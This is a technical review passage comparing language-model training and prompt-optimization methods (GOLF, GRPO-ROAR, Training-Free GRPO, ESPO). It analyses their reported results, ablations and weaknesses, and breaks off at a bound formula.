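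GOLF matched GRPO's final scores on Llama in less than half as many training steps, hence the claim that it is about 2.2 times as sample-efficient. But each GOLF step generates twice as many texts, eight attempts and eight refinements, so GOLF is only about 1.1 times as efficient per generated text. More sampling alone doesn't explain GOLF's higher final scores. When GRPO was given sixteen attempts per prompt, its average on five of the scores rose from 38.84 to 41.08, compared with GOLF's 49.55. Without the doubtful column, GOLF's lead over this larger run falls to 4.8 points.

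GOLF's gains in other areas are smaller but more consistent. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen-3-8B averaged 57.2% with GRPO, 57.0% with Critique-GRPO and 60.3% with GOLF. On two tests of following precise instructions, it averaged 60.2%, 61.0% and 63.1% respectively.

When GOLF inserted the best refinement into every group, including groups that already contained successes, the Llama average on five scores fell from 49.55 to 35.99, below ordinary GRPO's 38.84. A version that trained the model to copy the refinements directly scored 36.14. So the refinements seem to help only where the model has no successes and training can compare the new answer with its failures.

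### One failed attempt or all of them

To find out what pooling adds, Huang and colleagues trained two reduced versions of GOLF. One refined a single failed attempt using that attempt's critique, and the other used all the failed attempts but no critiques. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the relative losses they reported. The open-ended results are for Llama, and the others are for Qwen-3-8B.

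| Tasks | Full GOLF | One attempt and its critique | All failed attempts, no critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (four scores) | 48.8 | 42.9 (−12.2%) | 39.6 (−18.9%) |
| Mathematics | 60.3 | 58.5 (−6.6%) | 58.1 (−4.9%) |
| Instruction following | 63.1 | 61.8 (−2.0%) | 60.8 (−3.6%) |

Both sources seem to matter, but some of these losses are less certain than the reported figures suggest. In mathematics, the average score falls by 3.0% without other attempts and 3.6% without critiques, while the reported losses are 6.6% and 4.9%. The averages therefore suggest that critiques are worth more than other attempts there, and the reported figures suggest the reverse. On open-ended tasks, 71% of the loss from using one attempt comes from the doubtful AlpacaEval column. The other three scores fall by about 5% on average, and one of them, WildBench, is higher with a single attempt. Huang and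 colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

The single-attempt version also lacks the critiques of the other attempts, so on open-ended tasks the experiment can't separate the value of more attempts from the value of more critiques. Mathematics is a cleaner test because every critique there contains the same information, that the answer is wrong and what the correct answer is.

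Even so, the experiment is a fairer measure of pooling than the comparison with Critique-GRPO. On the four open-ended scores, Critique-GRPO averages 37.0, single-attempt GOLF 42.9 and full GOLF 48.8. About half of GOLF's lead therefore comes from something other than pooling, perhaps from training the model to refine. The split is similar in mathematics, where the three methods score 57.0, 58.5 and 60.3 respectively.

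In a separate experiment without training, Huang and colleagues took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen-3-8B had failed in all four attempts and had the model write four refinements for each, with different information in the prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Problems solved at least once | Refinements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the solution is wrong | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.65% |
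| A critique from a larger model | 27.6% | 17.00% |
| Both | 30.4% | 17.55% |

Failed attempts were useful on their own but added little once the model had a good critique. With both, the model solved 14 more of the 500 problems than with the critique alone, and 11 more of its 2,000 refinements were correct.

Some of the 18.8% may be unrelated to the failed attempts. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that a model that answers correctly after reading several wrong solutions may have combined their good steps or solved the problem from scratch. Telling these apart requires letting the model try again without seeing any solutions. The first row of the table is the closest to that control, but its prompt still includes a wrong solution. That could have hurt the model's performance, since a fresh set of 2,000 attempts would probably have produced at least a few correct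 answers.

### Learning from successes in the group

GOLF's refinement prompt contains only failures. SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), can also show the model a successful attempt from the same group, along with feedback such as error messages. SDPO then trains the model towards the predictions the model makes with that extra material. In Huang and colleagues' test on programming problems, the two methods scored almost the same, with 47.71% for GOLF and 47.51% for SDPO.

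SDPO depends more on the group containing a success. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO performs substantially worse with one attempt per prompt, when it has only the feedback on that attempt. When a group contains both successes and failures, using both seems best. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) held the attempts fixed and changed only which of them the model was given while acting as its own teacher. The model's scores predicted which attempts were correct more accurately when it was given both successes and failures than when it was given successes alone.

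Several agent runs can be too long to fit in one prompt. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model write three key points about each run separately and then merges them into one guideline for the task. This keeps the prompt short, but a difference between runs is lost if neither set of points includes it. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gets a training signal from failed runs without making new attempts. For a small model trained with GRPO, this raised success on the household tasks in AlfWorld from 72.8% to 74.5%.

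GOLF has a further weakness in mathematics. The refinement prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction not to work backwards from it, but the reward can't enforce that instruction because the checker tests only the final answer. GOLF may therefore insert a refinement with bad reasoning and a correct final answer, and train the model to imitate it.

### How GRPO-ROAR measures agreement

Ordinary GRPO has a similar problem, since it gives full reward to any attempt with the right answer. Checking the reasoning usually takes a person or another model. Son and colleagues instead compare each attempt's reasoning with that of the others in its group. For attempts i and j, the similarity is

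s(i, j) = 0.5 × (similarity of meaning) + 0.5 × (word overlap)

Similarity of meaning is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. Word overlap is an F1 score, which is high when each text contains most of the other's words. The agreement of attempt i is its average similarity to the K − 1 other attempts:

aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i

The experiments use K = 6. Each attempt gets 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for a correct answer, and correct attempts also get their agreement score aᵢ. A correctly formatted, correct attempt with agreement 0.8 therefore gets 3.8 points, while a wrong attempt gets at most 1. GRPO-ROAR still includes wrong attempts when it measures how typical a correct attempt is.

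A training run took about 11.3 hours with or without the comparison. A version that used a language model to score each group took almost 22 hours, cost $42.97 in fees, and was less accurate.

### Whether typical reasoning is better reasoning

The idea is based on a comparison of correct attempts. Son and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained with GRPO, attempt each of 272 science and mathematics problems 32 times. For each problem with at least five correct attempts, they picked the correct attempt that agreed most with the other correct ones and the one that agreed least, which gave 126 pairs. They labelled the reasoning without seeing the agreement scores.

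| Reasoning behind a correct answer | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 47% | 31% |
| Spurious | 22% | 35% |

Spurious reasoning contains an uncorrected error or doesn't support the answer. In the remaining attempts, the model made an error and then fixed it. The largest difference was in internal contradictions, which were 21 percentage points more common among the low-agreement attempts. Agreement is thus a sign of quality, but a weak one, since more than a fifth of the most typical solutions were spurious and almost a third of the least typical were valid.

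Training on agreement appeared to improve the reasoning. Another blind audit covered 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly. In that audit, 18% of GRPO-ROAR's solutions were spurious, compared with 32% for GRPO and 37% for DRA-GRPO, a method that gives more weight to attempts unlike the others. When a language model applied the same guidelines, the improvement was smaller, with rates of 35% for GRPO-ROAR, 42% for GRPO and 40% for DRA-GRPO. In a human audit of a 4-billion-parameter model, the spurious rate fell from 36% to 29%.

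The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. The headline result is a rise of 6.0 points on five mathematics benchmarks, from 49.5% to 55.5%, but it comes from a single training run. Son and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds for each model size:

| Model size | Change with each seed, in points | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +0.1, −0.9, +6.0 | +1.7 |
| 4 billion | −1.1, +2.8, +2.6 | +1.4 |

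Two of the six results are negative and the results vary widely, so the true gain could be close to zero. The published confidence interval for the headline result, 1.6 to 10.6 points, accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The tests of the method's design call for the same caution. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 51.9% when agreement on wrong answers was rewarded as well. That change is in the expected direction, but it also comes from comparing single runs.

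### Rewarding a shared mistake

Rewarding agreement can favor an error that most attempts share. In one problem, the task was to find the price of barley in a small country that trades freely at a world price of $1. Demand is 4 − P and supply is P, so at $1 people want three bushels, farmers grow one, and the country imports two. Both solutions in the pair had the correct price, but one had the country exporting the two bushels. That solution's agreement score was 0.788, compared with 0.671 for the correct one, so GRPO-ROAR would have given the larger reward to the solution with the mistake.

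The answer check limits this problem to mistakes that don't change the final answer. Without the check, agreement is a much riskier reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an attempt earns a reward if it matches the most common answer in its group, even if that answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a round of training can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model near its current behaviour. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and β = 1, one round can raise this to 80% and a second to 92%.

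They also trained a small Qwen model this way. At first it did as well as a model trained on the true answers, but later its accuracy fell while the agreement reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Average scores can hide this damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems and found that accuracy fell on 21.6% of them, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. The damage varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%, mainly because Qwen already got most of them right.

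TTRL still raises average accuracy. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) measured a mean gain of 20.4 points over untrained models across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Reinforcing the majority answer makes a model more reliable on problems it usually gets right but entrenches its errors on the rest. *TRUER* (2026) reports that most of the reward errors that remain after such training are rewards for wrong answers.

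### Losing variety

GRPO-ROAR could also discourage valid but unusual solutions. Suppose all six attempts at a problem are correct, but five use one method and the sixth uses another. If the similarity is 0.8 between attempts that share a method and 0.6 otherwise, each of the five has an agreement of (4 × 0.8 + 0.6)/5 = 0.76, and the sixth has 0.60.

Ordinary GRPO would leave the model unchanged, because all six rewards are equal. With the agreement bonus, the sixth reward is 0.16 lower than the other five. Son and colleagues say they use standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even this small gap produces large advantages. Each of the five gets about +0.45 and the sixth gets −2.24, the same advantages that ordinary GRPO would assign if only the sixth answer were wrong.

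GRPO tends to reduce variety even without this bonus. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, attribute this to sampling. If a model uses one correct method 60% of the time and another 20%, the first appears three times as often in its groups and gets about three times as much total reinforcement. The gap widens with each update until the rarer method stops appearing. *ReCo* (2026) measured the effect during GRPO training and found that attempts grew steadily more alike as rewards rose.

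Son and colleagues checked whether their method makes the model settle on one final answer. At least three of four attempts gave the same answer on 48.8% of problems, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 66.2% to 68.3%, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. These results suggest that the method doesn't reduce the variety of final answers, but they don't show whether the model still uses as many approaches, since different approaches can lead to the same answer.

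Lochab and colleagues take the opposite approach and strengthen the training signal for correct solutions that the model rarely produces. On the AIME 2024 competition, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 points over GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive. The better choice probably depends on how the model will be used. Someone who needs one answer with sound reasoning may accept less variety, but a method like GOLF needs attempts that fail in different ways, because the model learns little more from eight copies of the same failure than from one.

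## Training-Free GRPO: turning a comparison of attempts into written lessons

GOLF and GRPO-ROAR both change the model's weights. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups and rewards but leaves the weights unchanged. The model compares its own attempts, writes down why some succeeded, and gets these lessons in its prompt for later problems.

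### From a number to a sentence

1. **Sample.** The model makes five attempts at a problem, with the current list of lessons in its prompt. The list starts empty. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
2. **Summarise.** In a separate call for each attempt, the same model writes a step-by-step summary. It sees the mark and the correct answer, and notes any errors and which lessons the attempt used.
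3. **Compare.** The model reads the five summaries together, along with the correct answer and the current list. It explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, then proposes lessons to add, change or delete.
4. **Edit.** A final call reads the proposals from every problem in the batch, merges those that overlap, and revises the list.

Step 3 replaces GRPO's numerical advantage with a written one:

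A_text = M(q, s₁, …, s_G, E)

Here M is the model, q the problem, s₁ to s_G the summaries and E the current list. A written comparison can show which step mattered, which a single number for the whole attempt can't. If it points to the wrong step, the mistake goes into the prompt for every later problem.

Cai and colleagues went through 100 training problems three times, editing the list once per pass. The run with a code-execution tool produced 48 lessons.

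### One geometry problem, two runs

The paper's worked example is a test problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus got it wrong without lessons and right with them, so the two runs can stand in for a small group of attempts.

Rectangles ABCD and EFGH each have a side on the same line, with D, E, C and F in that order. The corners A, D, H and G lie on a circle. Given BC = 16, AB = 107, FG = 17 and EF = 184, the task is to find CE.

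If x is the unknown length and D is at the origin with A at height 16, the circle's centre is at height 8 and horizontal position 199 − x, halfway between H and G. The runs differ in where they put the second rectangle.

- **Without lessons, above the line.** H and G are 9 units above the centre, so (199 − x)² + 8² = 92² + 9². This gives x ≈ 106.9.
- **With lessons, below the line.** H and G are 25 units below the centre, so (199 − x)² + 8² = 92² + 25². This gives x = 104 or x = 294. Since CE is part of a side of length 107, the answer is 104, which is correct.

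A good comparison would reveal this choice and might produce the lesson "if the text doesn't say which side of a line a figure is on, try both".

Cai and colleagues instead credit four lessons already on the list. One of them, to check that a solution lies within its segment, does rule out 294, but none is about which side of the line to use. They attribute the better placement to a lesson about phrases like "beyond B", but the problem has no such phrase. They also blame the first run's failure on missing checks, but that run's answer satisfies every condition stated in the problem and is ruled out only by the AIME convention that answers are whole numbers. Part of this published explanation is therefore plausible but wrong, and a model that writes its own lessons can make the same mistake.

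### Scores and cost

The table gives accuracy before and after learning, in percent, averaged over 32 runs of each problem.

| Model | Code tool | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | No | 68.6 → 72.6 | 52.9 → 54.0 | $8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Yes | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 | $18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Yes | 71.0 → 73.1 | 61.8 → 63.2 | $8 |
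| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 | $3 |

All ten scores rose, but not by much. The largest gain was 5.9 points, which is less than two of the 30 AIME problems set each year. On WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require navigating websites, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus went from 63.2% to 67.8% after practising on 100 other questions. The same team has since built the method into its agent software, described in *Youtu-Agent* (2025).

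Cai and colleagues compare the $18 cost with about $10,000 for ReTool, which trained the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model and reached 67.0% on AIME 2024. But DeepSeek scored 80.0% without lessons, so most of its lead over ReTool comes from the choice of model. ReTool's training raised its model's score by 37 points, whereas lessons raised the score of the similarly sized Qwen3-32B by 4.4. Lessons therefore look like a cheap way to modestly improve a model too large or too closed to train.

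### What the comparison adds

Cai and colleagues also changed where the lessons came from, using DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with the code tool.

| Source of the lessons | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written without any attempts | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| One attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts, no correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Five attempts and correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

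Averaged over the two years, lessons from single attempts add 0.9 points and lessons from groups of five add about 4. That suggests using groups accounts for more than three quarters of the gain. However, five attempts contain five times as much material as one. The study doesn't include a fairer control, which would critique all five separately and then pool the critiques.

Lessons the model wrote from general knowledge didn't help. When the model wasn't given the correct answers, it had to guess which attempts were right, partly from how many agreed, and most of the gain disappeared.

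The same tests on web questions used only 51 questions, which is too few to show much, since one question changes a score by about two percentage points. QwQ-32B's score fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of one question, and Cai and colleagues conclude from this that the method needs a capable model.

### When every attempt fails

Training-Free GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *More Rules, Longer Lists?* on tasks where no group contained both. Their agents write programs that count records under a partly hidden rule. In one task, the program must leave out flights in "review queue B8", and the agent knows only that Lufthansa is in the queue. The label stands for the founding airlines of Star Alliance. Feedback on a failed practice attempt shows that Thai Airways is also in the queue and ITA Airways isn't.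 The final test includes other founding members, such as United.

The first attempt usually fails because the agent hasn't yet learned about Thai Airways. With Training-Free GRPO, all four attempts in the group failed, so the method stored no lessons and the next group failed for the same reason. Its list of lessons stayed empty throughout, and with the model GPT-6-Luna it scored 48.0%, compared with 47.8% for an agent that never learns.

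Other methods did learn from single failures. Dynamic Cheatsheet and the similar agentic context engineering (ACE), Zhang and colleagues' playbook method, both update their notes after every attempt. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, they reached about 78%, compared with 32.5% for an agent that never learns. The benchmark favours these methods because its feedback states the missing fact outright, but the result still shows that waiting for a success to compare against can waste useful information.

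When every attempt in a group fails, one remedy is to borrow a success from elsewhere. *ModularRSI* (2026) paired each of 150 all-failed groups with a successful run from an earlier encounter with the same task. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) instead changes what the model looks for. In a mixed group, the model looks for the earliest step where success and failure diverged. In an all-failed group, it looks for repeated mistakes and guesses at a correct approach, without a successful run to confirm it.

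### Lessons that fit one problem

In their prompts, Cai and colleagues ask for general lessons of at most 32 words, but some of the results are still close to the solution of one problem. According to one lesson, points on concentric circles have the smallest circumradius when they are in line along a ray, and this circumradius is half the difference between the largest and smallest radius. Few other problems could use this lesson, and its wording is misleading. Three points on a line have no circumcircle, so only the innermost and outermost points can be on the ray.

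Qiu and colleagues measured how much this narrowness matters by checking what the agents' notes contained about each label. The resulting programs handled 89% of the unseen members correctly when the notes named the hidden category or listed its members, but only 9% when the notes contained just the examples from practice.

With GPT-6-Luna, ACE passed 95% of its practice levels but only 8% of the tests with unseen members, because a list of exceptions was enough to pass practice. In one note, ACE instructed the agent to go by "the exact airline value". Adding a hint that each label stands for a well-known grouping raised ACE's overall score from 52.5% to 71.5%. The model already had enough evidence without the hint, but it hadn't looked for a category that explained the examples.

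### A second opinion on each lesson

In Training-Free GRPO, one model makes the attempts, explains them and edits the list of lessons, with no outside check on its explanations. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An airline agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores a lesson to reorder them and retry. The new steps still include the forbidden payment. Zhu and colleagues call this a self-confirmation trap.

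The Execute-Distill-Verify method divides the work among three different models. Two of them each attempt the task twice. The third compares the four runs and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then vote separately on each lesson, which is added to the list only if both approve. They can use the task's rules and the tools' responses, but they don't have the correct answers.

The table compares this method with simpler ones. Human annotators determined the error rates by reviewing lessons from retail tasks, without knowing which method produced each lesson. The success rates are for new tasks in airline, retail and telecom customer service.

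| How the lessons were made | Lessons that endorse an error | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| One run, reviewed by the model that made it | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Four runs by one model, compared by that model | 11.0% | 81.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 5.0% | 85.1% |

Both methods that compared four runs helped on new tasks, while reflection on single runs barely did. The vote seems to matter less than comparing runs. On retail tasks that the agents had already practised, success was 88.6% with the vote, 87.1% without it and 82.2% with no lessons. Adding a similar vote to the one-model method raised its score by only 0.4 points.

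Of every 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct. The vote kept 68, of which about 66 were correct, so it removed most of the wrong lessons but also about 14 correct ones. The two voters' mistakes in approving wrong lessons were nearly independent. One voter approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%, so if their votes were independent, both would approve about 13% (0.40 × 0.32). They both approved 12%. Using different models may explain this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons this test covered, so the match could be luck.

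Deleting or correcting a bad lesson can raise an agent's success rate. In selected retail cases where the agent had retrieved a bad lesson, it succeeded in 40% of 60 runs. Success rose to 55% when the researchers deleted the lesson and to 65% when they corrected it.

The voting models check each lesson against the existing runs but never try it out. They also produced those runs, so if both misread a rule in the same way, they will probably approve a lesson that repeats the misreading.

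### Testing an explanation on other runs

Sometimes a success and a failure differ in only one important way, which makes the cause of the failure clear. In a case from *ModularRSI*, the instructions were to exclude records with no category, but the old code kept them. One run followed the instructions and produced 47 rows, while the other followed the code and failed because its 52 rows included five with no category.

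Most pairs of runs differ in several ways. Suppose a successful household run washed the knife before putting it on the table and also searched the left drawer first, while a failed run did neither. Both differences explain the pair equally well, so a reflector could write a lesson about drawers. Other runs can expose this mistake, but the original two can't, because the lesson was written to fit them. If half of all runs search the left drawer first and it makes no difference, the chance that it lines up perfectly with three more successes and three more failures is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. It also helps to let the reflector report that it found no consistent difference, and *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) includes "no systematic difference" among the permitted answers.

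Ji, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDuet*, score lessons on such held-out runs while also training the model's weights. For each task the model makes eight runs. A larger model compares one success with one failure and writes a lesson, which they call a skill. The other runs, at most six, are for scoring. For each held-out run r, let Δᵣ be the average change in the log-probability of the model's recorded words when its prompt contains the lesson instead of neutral filler of the same length. The score is

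Strength = average of |Δᵣ| over the held-out runs

Every ten training steps, the half of the lessons with the highest scores go into a lasting list.

This is weaker than the test in the drawer example, because Strength ignores whether each run succeeded. Suppose a good lesson changes the log-probability by +0.2 on successes and −0.2 on failures. A harmful lesson with the opposite effects gets the same score, 0.2. Strength measures how much a lesson changes the log-probability, in either direction, so a false explanation can score well. Using held-out runs only ensures that the lesson affects more than the two runs it came from.

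A signed score would subtract the average change on failures from the average change on successes, giving +0.4 for the good lesson and −0.4 for the harmful one. *UniSkill* (2026) uses such a score, with one held-out success and one held-out failure. But when Ji and colleagues tried a signed score on AlfWorld, it did worse than Strength. They argue that a lesson can make an old successful response more likely without improving future decisions.

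On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 119 of 128 test runs with Strength and 114 with lessons picked at random. Without a lasting list, it completed 112 whether the lessons came from comparing a success with a failure or from single runs, so the comparison added nothing on its own here. On AlfWorld, the full method succeeded in 138 of 140 runs, compared with 134 for single-run lessons without a list. Each result comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

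The most direct test of a lesson is to run tasks with and without it. *Let the Agent Search* (2026), which adapts Training-Free GRPO to questions about when events happened, keeps the lessons that most improve accuracy on a separate set of questions. Ji and colleagues replaced the old list of lessons only if the new one did at least as well on 32 tasks, run twice each. The best WebShop score was 85.9% with this check and 93.0% without it. The check may have been too noisy, since at a success rate near 90%, two equally good lists could easily differ by five points over 64 runs each.

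A lesson that passes such a test may not keep working. Ji and colleagues gave a model the same fixed lessons throughout 150 steps of training on AlfWorld. The lessons raised success by 27 points during the first 50 steps but lowered it by 2 points during the last 50. Training-Free GRPO avoids this problem as long as the model stays frozen, but a developer who switches to a new model would need to test the old lessons again.

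## ESPO: grouping errors to revise a prompt

Training-Free GRPO compares several attempts at one problem, while prompt optimizers usually learn from failures on many different problems. They run a prompt on practice questions, show a reflector some of the wrong answers, and ask it for a better prompt. Failures that share a cause form an *error cluster*, and one general instruction may fix them all. In *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the reflector reads every failure at once and sorts them into clusters before it changes the prompt.

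### Earlier ways to pool errors

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that shows a model four errors at a time and has it write four criticisms of the prompt. The model makes one edit per criticism, and a search keeps the best four prompts for the next round. On four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the new prompts scored 15.3% higher than the originals on average. But ProTeGi picks the four errors at random, so they may have nothing in common.

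*SCULPT* (Kumar, Venkata and colleagues, 2024) critiques each wrong answer separately and then groups the critiques. One version groups them by type of error, and another by the part of the prompt they concern, such as an instruction or example. On ten tasks with GPT-4o, the original prompts averaged 54.9. SCULPT raised this to 60.5 without grouping, 61.7 with grouping by error and 62.1 with grouping by prompt part. Grouping therefore helped, but most of the gain came from the rest of the method.

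*GreenTEA* (Dong, Shang and Olinto, 2025) clusters wrong answers using embeddings and gives the reflector only the largest cluster to critique. Training accuracy rose faster and further than when the reflector got randomly chosen errors, but the paper reports this comparison only for training questions. Embeddings mainly capture topic and wording, so two questions about trains can land in one cluster even if the model misread the first and made an arithmetic error in the second.

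### How ESPO works

1. **Collect.** The model answers 70 training questions with the starting prompt. ESPO keeps every wrong answer, along with the question and the correct answer.
2. **Diagnose.** The reflector reads all the errors and sorts them into three to seven clusters. It gives each cluster a name, a root cause, a list of its errors and a suggested fix.
3. **Propose.** The reflector writes new prompts using four strategies. It revises the prompt to address each root cause, shortens it by merging rules, softens or removes rules that apply too often, and adds facts drawn from the errors.
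4. **Combine and refine.** ESPO scores the candidates on 30 validation questions. The reflector merges the strengths of the best ones and revises them again. This happens twice, with at most ten candidates kept.
5. **Select.** ESPO draws 20 random samples of 30 from the validation questions, with replacement, so each sample repeats some questions and omits others. The prompt that wins the most samples is the final one, and ties go to the shorter prompt.

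In the published algorithm, ESPO diagnoses only the starting prompt. If a revised prompt causes a new kind of error, the reflector never sorts it into a cluster.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the reflector sorted 16 mislabelled tweets into five clusters. In one cluster, the model had labelled factual sports reports positive because of words like "wins" and "legend", and the suggested fix was to treat factual reports as neutral. In another, the model had labelled rankings such as "top 5 teams" neutral instead of positive, and the suggested fix was to treat rankings as positive even when stated factually. A reflector given only the sports reports could easily write a rule that made the errors on rankings worse. Even with both fixes, it's unclear how to label a factual report that a team has reached the top five.

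### Twelve errors in three clusters

In an invented example, a prompt asks a model to label customer messages "urgent" or "not urgent", and the model mislabels twelve.

| Errors | What they have in common | Edit based on the cluster | Edit based on one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The model goes by tone. It marks three angry messages about trivial matters urgent and two polite reports of serious faults not urgent. | Judge the problem described, whatever the tone. | Messages in capital letters are not urgent. |
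| 4 | The customer mentions in passing a deadline that is less than a day away. | Compare any deadline with the date of the message. | Messages about tax returns are urgent. |
| 3 | The message quotes an older one about a fault that someone has since fixed. | Ignore quoted text. | Messages about printers are not urgent. |

Each edit in the last column fixes the error it came from but may cause errors on other messages. The risk is greatest in the tone cluster, because its errors go in opposite directions. After seeing one angry message, a reflector might tell the model to mark fewer messages urgent, which wouldn't fix the errors on polite reports of serious faults. A strong reflector might still find the general rule from a single message, but it couldn't tell how common the problem was.

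Small samples also miss whole clusters. A random sample of three of these twelve errors includes one from each cluster only 27% of the time, and includes no quoted message 38% of the time. A reflector that reads all twelve is given errors from every cluster, although a single call that has to condense too many critiques can leave out the specific ones.

### Accuracy and prompt length

The main comparison is with GEPA, which improves a prompt over many rounds and, according to Liu and colleagues, reflects on about three errors at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered the questions and reflected on the errors. Every method started from a deliberately bad prompt, such as one with an instruction to lean towards "negative". The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test questions per dataset (for PUPA, a score for similarity of meaning) and prompt length in characters.

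| Dataset | Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO | GEPA length | ESPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | Sentiment | 37.6 | 68.6 | 74.8 | 1,279 | 774 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 23.2 | 89.6 | 94.5 | 1,163 | 766 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 32.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 660 | 660 |
| HotpotQA | Questions needing several facts | 25.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 2,845 | 1,008 |
| ScoNe | Logical inference | 49.0 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 1,948 | 1,124 |
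| HoVer | Fact checking | 48.0 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 2,736 | 1,934 |
| PUPA | Protecting private details | 1.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 2,518 | 765 |
| Average | | 31.1 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 1,878 | 1,004 |

ESPO's average lead is 3.8 points, and three more runs gave almost the same figure. Three optimizers from the DSPy toolkit did much worse, averaging 50.9% or less, although one of them, MIPROv2, nearly matched ESPO on Tweet with 74.4%. Optimizing a prompt with ESPO cost between $10 and $26 per dataset.

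ESPO also did better than GEPA when starting from a competent prompt, averaging 75.9% to GEPA's 71.1%, so its lead doesn't depend on a bad starting prompt, which could favour a method that diagnoses it thoroughly. Shorter prompts don't explain the lead either. When Liu and colleagues limited the length of GEPA's prompts, the average length fell to 1,171 characters and accuracy stayed at 71.0%.

ESPO also had the best average on four other models, but these results are less convincing. Its largest lead over GEPA, 9.6 points on Qwen3-32B, comes mostly from GSM8K, where ESPO scored 91.4% and GEPA scored 35.4%. Without GSM8K, the lead is 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues say they optimized the prompts separately for each model, but on four datasets, including GSM8K, GEPA's prompts for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral are exactly as long as its prompts for Sonnet. This suggests they reused GEPA's Sonnet prompts,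 which would put GEPA at a disadvantage.

### What the diagnosis adds

Liu and colleagues added each part of ESPO to GEPA separately. Diagnosing every error raised average accuracy over the seven datasets from 70.9% to 73.2%, selection by resampling raised it to 72.5%, and the four strategies raised it to 72.4%. Diagnosis helped most, though each figure comes from a single run. It barely affected prompt length, which fell substantially only when they combined all three parts.

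On Tweet, they also varied how many errors the reflector saw while keeping the rest of ESPO the same.

| Errors shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71.0% |
| 8 | 69.8% |
| 15 | 72.6% |
| All | 74.8% |

Using more errors seems to help, but the gain between the last two rows is suspicious. Liu and colleagues describe 15 errors as about 94% coverage, which implies 16 in total, so those rows differ by one error. One more error is unlikely to produce a 2.2-point gain. A total of 16 is also odd, because a prompt that gets only 37.6% of test tweets right should fail on about 44 of the 70 training tweets.

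ESPO without full diagnosis scores 71.0% in this table but 67.6% in another test on the same dataset, even though the settings appear to be identical. That 3.4-point gap is larger than the 2.0 points that diagnosis alone added to GEPA on Tweet.

These experiments also can't separate the value of grouping errors from the value of seeing more of them. That would take a control in which the reflector reads every error but doesn't group them. SCULPT's comparison comes closer, because the same kind of errors are critiqued with and without grouping, and grouping added between one and two points.

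### A bound that promises too much

Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the expected test accuracy of the final prompt:

E[accuracy] ≥ A* − min bₖ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) − O(√(ln K / (nB)))

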